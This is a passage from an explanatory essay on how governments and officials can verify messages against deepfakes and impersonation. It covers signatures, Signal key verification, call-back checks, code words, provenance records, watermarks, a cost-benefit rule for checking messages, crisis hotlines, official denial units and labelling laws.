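RealityChek's *How Governments Will Deal With Deepfakes of Presidents* suggests that a president's office could sign every recorded statement in this way. The idea is sound, but a valid signature shows only that someone with the key signed the file, and that person might be an aide or a thief. An unsigned file may still be genuine. Viewers also have to know which public key belongs to the president's office, since any forger can create a pair of keys and label them with the president's name.

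#### Whose key is it?

Messaging apps also face this last difficulty. Signal's servers tell each phone which public key belongs to which number, so anyone who took control of them could hand out the wrong key and read or alter messages in transit. Users could guard against this by comparing a long "safety number" in person or through another channel, but almost nobody did, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit*.

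Signal automated key verification in August 2026. As Yen explains in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (2026), Signal now records every key change in a log that only grows. A phone can find a contact's current key in a log of a billion entries by checking about 30 of them, because each check rules out half of the remaining entries. Two outside companies, Cloudflare and Trail of Bits, sign only one version of each log update, so Signal can't show one version to the sender and another to the recipient. Every phone also checks its own entry from time to time and would detect a key that its owner never created.

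Yen says that the check does not identify who controls a number or username. It would not have exposed the fake Rubio. The account belonged to the impostor, so its key would have been the right one for that account, and a target who had its number could have seen a green tick. If the target had only a username, the check would not have worked. A verified key is useful once a person has established that the account belongs to the minister, which the software does not do.

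#### Stolen accounts

Hackers can also take over an account that its contacts have verified. *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), by the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that hackers linked to Russian intelligence had got into thousands of individual accounts worldwide. The targets included current and former officials, soldiers, politicians and journalists. The hackers posed as the app's support staff and asked for codes, or sent a link that added their own device to the victim's account. They did not break the apps' encryption.

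The second trick, linking the thief's device to the victim's account, is worse for the victim's contacts. A full takeover locks the victim out and normally changes the safety number, which warns anyone who notices. A linked device shares the victim's keys, so the thief's messages look exactly like the victim's, and the victim may keep using the account without suspecting anything. In a June 2026 update, the FBI and CISA added that a thief with a stolen backup key might also be able to use it against the victim's new account until the victim generates another key.

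### Second channels and code words

A second-channel check means confirming a message by a route that its sender did not supply. The foreign ministers who rang the State Department in January 2025 to ask about Rubio's texts did this. It is the cheapest defence against a stolen account, but it works only if the thief does not also control the second route. A thief who has taken over a minister's phone may be able to send a Signal message and also answer the text asking whether it was real. Calling the minister's private office or embassy avoids this because another person has to answer.

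People skip the call-back check mainly because it is awkward. A junior aide has to tell a man who may be the prime minister of Ukraine that someone will ring him back. Offices can remove most of the awkwardness by calling everyone back, so that the check doesn't imply suspicion of a particular caller. They should also record who made the check, which nobody seems to have done in the Wallace case.

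Code words work even when the forger has the right account and the right voice, as long as nobody has typed the word into that account. The FBI suggested in May 2025 that officials agree on a secret word with their families. But an impostor can ask one relative for the word and then use it on the others. A numbered list solves this. The person receiving the call asks for word 14, and afterwards both sides cross it out, much as the hotline's operators used each stretch of tape once.

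A code word also has to reach both sides safely before they need it, and two ministers who have never met don't have one. Impostors exploited this gap when they called new leaders in their first weeks in office. An ambassador could close it by handing over a new minister's phone number, safety number and a short list of code words on paper, ideally in the minister's first few days.

### Provenance records and watermarks

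Signatures and call-backs suit messages to a known recipient. A public clip can instead carry a provenance record, which is signed data attached to the file that shows who issued it and how they made or edited it. The usual standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program writes the record, includes a hash of the picture or video, and signs both. Each later program that supports the standard adds its own signed entry, so a viewer can see that a broadcaster cropped the clip but did not replace the sound.

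Anyone can strip the record by taking a screenshot, and many platforms have removed it when they compress uploads. This makes a missing record hard to interpret. Suppose every fake lacks a record and so does a share *a* of genuine clips. Then

odds that a clip without a record is fake = prior odds ÷ *a*

If 95% of genuine clips have no signed record, a missing record raises the odds that a clip is fake by only about 5%. If only 1% of a ministry's genuine clips lack one, a missing record multiplies the odds by 100, so a clip that had a one in 100 chance of being fake now has about an even chance. Signing therefore helps little unless the ministry signs everything and viewers check its own website instead of a copy on X.

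Universal signing would also help liars. A leaked recording never has its subject's signature, and a minister whose office signs every speech could cite the missing signature as proof that an embarrassing tape is fake. Governments that adopt signing should say from the start that it covers only what they publish, and that a missing signature is not evidence of whether a leak is real.

#### The embassy's Putin selfie

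A watermark is a pattern that a generator hides in its output, which software can detect but people can't see. After the summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in India on 12 and 13 September 2026, Russia's embassy in South Africa posted an image of Vladimir Putin taking a selfie with nine other leaders, captioned "#BRICS is a Superpower." A watermark exposed the image as a fake. Summers reports in *Russian embassy's Putin selfie is an AI-generated fake* that OpenAI's verification tool identified it as the product of the company's software.

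Ordinary reporting would have been enough, since the picture shows the presidents of Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, and neither attended. A similar image, which also failed OpenAI's test, included a former Iranian president who died in 2024.

The picture contains no forged words from Putin, and it would pass any check of the sender's identity, such as a signature or a verified key, because the embassy posted it from its own account. These checks show who published something, but viewers still have to decide whether to believe the publisher. Euronews' *Russia shares AI-generated Putin selfie as use of artificial content spreads* (2026) describes the post as part of a growing habit of using AI-generated content among public figures and institutions, which researchers say can undermine trust.

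Watermarks miss fakes from any generator that doesn't add them, including free models from which a user has removed that step, and heavy editing can damage the pattern. A watermark can also show only that a message was made with AI, not whether it came from the official. Netanyahu's address in Farsi used an AI voice but was a real statement by his office, and a fake recorded by a hired mimic would have no watermark.

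### When a check is worth its cost

No office can ring back about every message, so it needs a rule. Let *r* be the share of messages of a given kind that are fake, *f* the chance that a fake passes without a check, and *D* the loss from acting on one. Without a check, the average loss per message is *r* × *f* × *D*. If a check costs *k* and catches every fake, it pays when

*k* < *r* × *f* × *D*

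Suppose a call back takes $50 worth of staff time, half of all fakes would otherwise pass, and acting on one would lose $1 million. Then *f* × *D* is $500,000, and the check pays once more than one message in 10,000 is fake. The figures in this table are invented, with *f* at one half throughout:

| Message | Cost of checking | Loss if it is fake | Check if more than this share are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
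| Request to move a meeting | $5 | $1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Request for a transfer | $50 | $1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Unannounced call from a head of government | $500 | $100 million | 1 in 100,000 |

By this rule, the man who lost US$3.8 million to a fake prime minister of Singapore should have checked the invitation even if only one in 38,000 like it was fake. Unexpected WhatsApp messages in the name of the secretary to the cabinet are surely fake far more often than that.

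The rule also suggests that AI has made a larger difference by making imitation cheaper than by making it better. Better imitation can at most double *f* here, from one half to one, while cheaper imitation can multiply *r* by ten or 100. That increase is enough that everybody should check a kind of message that nobody needed to check before.

A check that catches only a share *q* of fakes is worth its cost when *k* is below *r* × *f* × *q* × *D*. If *q* is 80%, the threshold in the $1 million example moves from one in 10,000 to one in 8,000, so even a check that misses one fake in five is worth having when the stakes are high. Checking a contact once, instead of checking each message, spreads the cost. Spending $50 to confirm a minister's number works out to $1 a message over the next 50 messages, but the saving disappears if somebody steals the account.

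Nobody has measured *r*, and *D* can't be put in money terms when the loss is a candid remark about an ally. An office can still sort messages by what the sender requests. Requests for money, codes, introductions, secrets or military action should be checked no matter who seems to have sent them, as should anything from a new number. A message that contains no request and reveals nothing can usually wait.

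### Leaders' calls, routine messages and public statements

For calls between leaders, Walker proposed exchanging encryption keys, screening callers better and using voice-recognition software. Voice recognition looked more promising in 2022 than it does now. In *Securing the Signal*, Steins (2025) rates voiceprints medium for security and high for risk of misuse, and iris scans high for security and low for risk of misuse. Steins wants each crisis device to check its user by voice, fingerprint, eye or face before it sends anything.

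An iris scan would stop a stranger from using a stolen device. But the recipient would see only the device's report that the scan matched, so each government would have to trust hardware that the other controls. Norwegian cipher machines solved this problem in 1963. Rival governments may also dislike enrolling their leaders' iris data in a shared system. And a device that only the leader can unlock would be useless to a successor if the leader died in the first hour of a war, so it would need a second authorised user, who would then be a second target.

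Governments can screen calls better without new equipment. American staff stopped the 2008 caller with checks that Pakistani staff could also have used but chose not to. Nearly every hoax call that reached a leader would have failed if the leader's office had refused to connect unannounced calls and always rung back through the other country's foreign ministry or embassy. Ringing back delays a conversation by minutes or hours, which doesn't matter for a courtesy call after an election.

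Governments handle too many routine messages to check them all this way. The Cipher Brief has published proposals for both sides to verify channels in advance and to require several independent confirmations before important actions. These proposals fit the checking rule because staff can chat freely on a verified account and confirm only requests for important actions. They would not stop a minister from giving away secrets in the chat itself.

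For public statements, the most useful measure is for a ministry to publish the complete recording and a transcript at a fixed address as soon as an event ends. Alt News exposed the Chaudhry clip by finding the footage it came from, and editors could do the same in minutes if every government kept its footage in an obvious place. Publishing more footage gives forgers more material, but they already have plenty.

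### When delay is the danger

The rule for checking leaves out the cost of holding up a genuine message. Call that cost *T*. A share 1 − *r* of messages are genuine, so the check now pays when

*k* + (1 − *r*) × *T* < *r* × *f* × *D*

If staff time is negligible, *f* is one half, and delaying a real warning does a tenth as much harm as acting on a false one, the check is worthwhile only if more than one message in six is fake. A missile warning could leave a leader with minutes to decide, so *T* might be much more than a tenth of *D*.

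*Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes a workshop in Geneva in February 2026 where diplomats, policy experts and technologists played out a crisis among four fictional nuclear states. In the scenario, damage to undersea cables cut the internet and secure military links. Participants soon could not tell deliberate deception from technical failure, and events moved faster than they could verify messages. They tried social media and public addresses, which increased distrust. Intermediaries and diplomats could confirm that a message was real but might take too long. These are preliminary findings from one exercise, and the organisers promote their own crisis communication system, but the trade-off between verification and speed is the one in the formula.

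The same article says that a deepfake of the UN secretary-general deceived Poland's president, Andrzej Duda. Walker's study for the same institute does not mention any use of AI in that call.

Governments can set up authentication before a crisis. If a hotline's keys are already in place, checking a message adds almost no delay, because a forgery without the key fails automatically. The hourly tests help by showing that the keys still work and that somebody is at the other end. Steins also proposes preset codes for particular messages, such as "No launch detected", which are quick to send and hard to misread. The institute's own system, CATALINK, would link the leaders of all nuclear-armed states through simple messaging devices and a separate global network. It would supplement existing hotlines and use open-source technology, according to an earlier report by the Institute for Security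 and Technology (2024), so that no government has to trust another's hidden software.

Some existing hotlines need attention first. Walker and Facini list a 2004 link between the Indian and Pakistani foreign ministries for clearing up misunderstandings in a crisis, which experts assume is out of use. Dawn's account of the 2008 alarm mentions no attempt to use it. The hotline between the American and Chinese leaders, agreed in 1997, has apparently never been used for a call, even when NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999.

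A genuine message can still be unclear. Steins describes how Russia warned American forces in Syria to leave a position, over a line that both sides knew to be authentic. The Americans replied that they were staying. The Russians misjudged what that meant, attacked, and suffered dozens of casualties.

### Denial units

India has gone further than most countries in organising official denials. On 9 March 2026 PIB Fact Check, the government's fact-checking unit, denounced a deepfake in which the army chief, General Dwivedi, appeared to say that India had a duty to tell Israel where an Iranian ship was. It linked to the original clip, from the Raisina Dialogue conference, and gave a WhatsApp number and an email address for reporting other fakes, according to Telangana Today's *Govt debunks deepfake video of Army Chief, warns of Pakistani disinformation campaign* (2026). The foreign ministry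 runs its own account, which it used in July to disown people who claimed to advise the ministry and sold sessions on how to work with it, according to *MEA Flags Fraudulent Social Media Handles* (2026).

Speed is the main argument for such units, because journalists and embassies know where to look when a clip appears. The Cipher Brief has urged American public figures to prepare similar responses in advance, with Taiwan as a model. The units also keep a permanent record. The 1982 guidance warned that a forgery can return years after its exposure, and the next editor to receive it can search that record for the old denial.

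The main argument against government fact-check units is that they judge claims about the government itself. On the same day as the Dwivedi denial, PIB Fact Check also rejected as false a claim that the navy's chief was preparing to resign. Readers could compare the Dwivedi deepfake with the original footage, but they had only the government's word on the resignation. In 2023 India tried to give a government unit more power through a rule under which platforms risked losing legal protection if they left up posts the unit had marked as false. The Bombay High Court struck the rule down in September 2024.

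A unit that only publishes its own denials, as PIB Fact Check does, is much less dangerous. It also has a reason not to deny genuine recordings, because journalists would doubt all its other denials if one were proven false. This deters false denials only where journalists are free to expose them.

### Labelling and impersonation laws

Some governments now require labels on AI material. Since September 2025, China has required both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data. India's rules of February 2026 require platforms to label synthetic content and cut the deadline for removing unlawful posts to three hours after an official order. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of their work to disclose that it is one, with lighter rules for satire and art. The Act also requires makers of AI generators to mark their output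 in a form that software can read.

Labels help most with people who never meant to deceive, such as a party that animates a crowd or an embassy that wants a cheerful picture. A forger leaves the label off, and if viewers come to expect labels on fakes, his unlabelled clip may look more trustworthy. The accounts targeting India were still posting deepfakes in July 2026, five months after the Indian rules took effect. Marks that the generator adds automatically are harder to leave off, but a forger can choose a model without them.

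Laws against impersonation apply regardless of the technology used. Impersonating an American federal official to obtain money or documents has long been a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison. The FCC ruled in February 2024 that existing limits on artificial voices in phone calls cover AI voice clones. A House bill under consideration in May 2025 sought higher penalties for impersonation with AI, according to NTD's *Malicious Actors Using AI to Impersonate Voices of Senior US Officials* (2025).

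Higher penalties raise *L*, the forger's loss if caught, but they matter only when *e*, the chance of being caught, is more than negligible. Police could reach Kramer and the former treasurer in Mexico. They can't reach a Russian intelligence officer posing as Signal's support staff, or a page owner in Vietnam unless his own government takes an interest. Spending on tracing callers and freezing transfers also raises *e*, and Italian police got Moratti's money frozen that way.

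Bans on deceptive political deepfakes raise free speech problems. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one because it conflicted with platforms' legal protection from liability for their users' posts and the other because it restricted speech too broadly. Supporters of such laws rightly reply that a false video released the night before a vote does harm that no later lawsuit can repair, but a judge usually can't establish overnight that a video is false. The official in the video can do that if people already know where to find the official's real statements.
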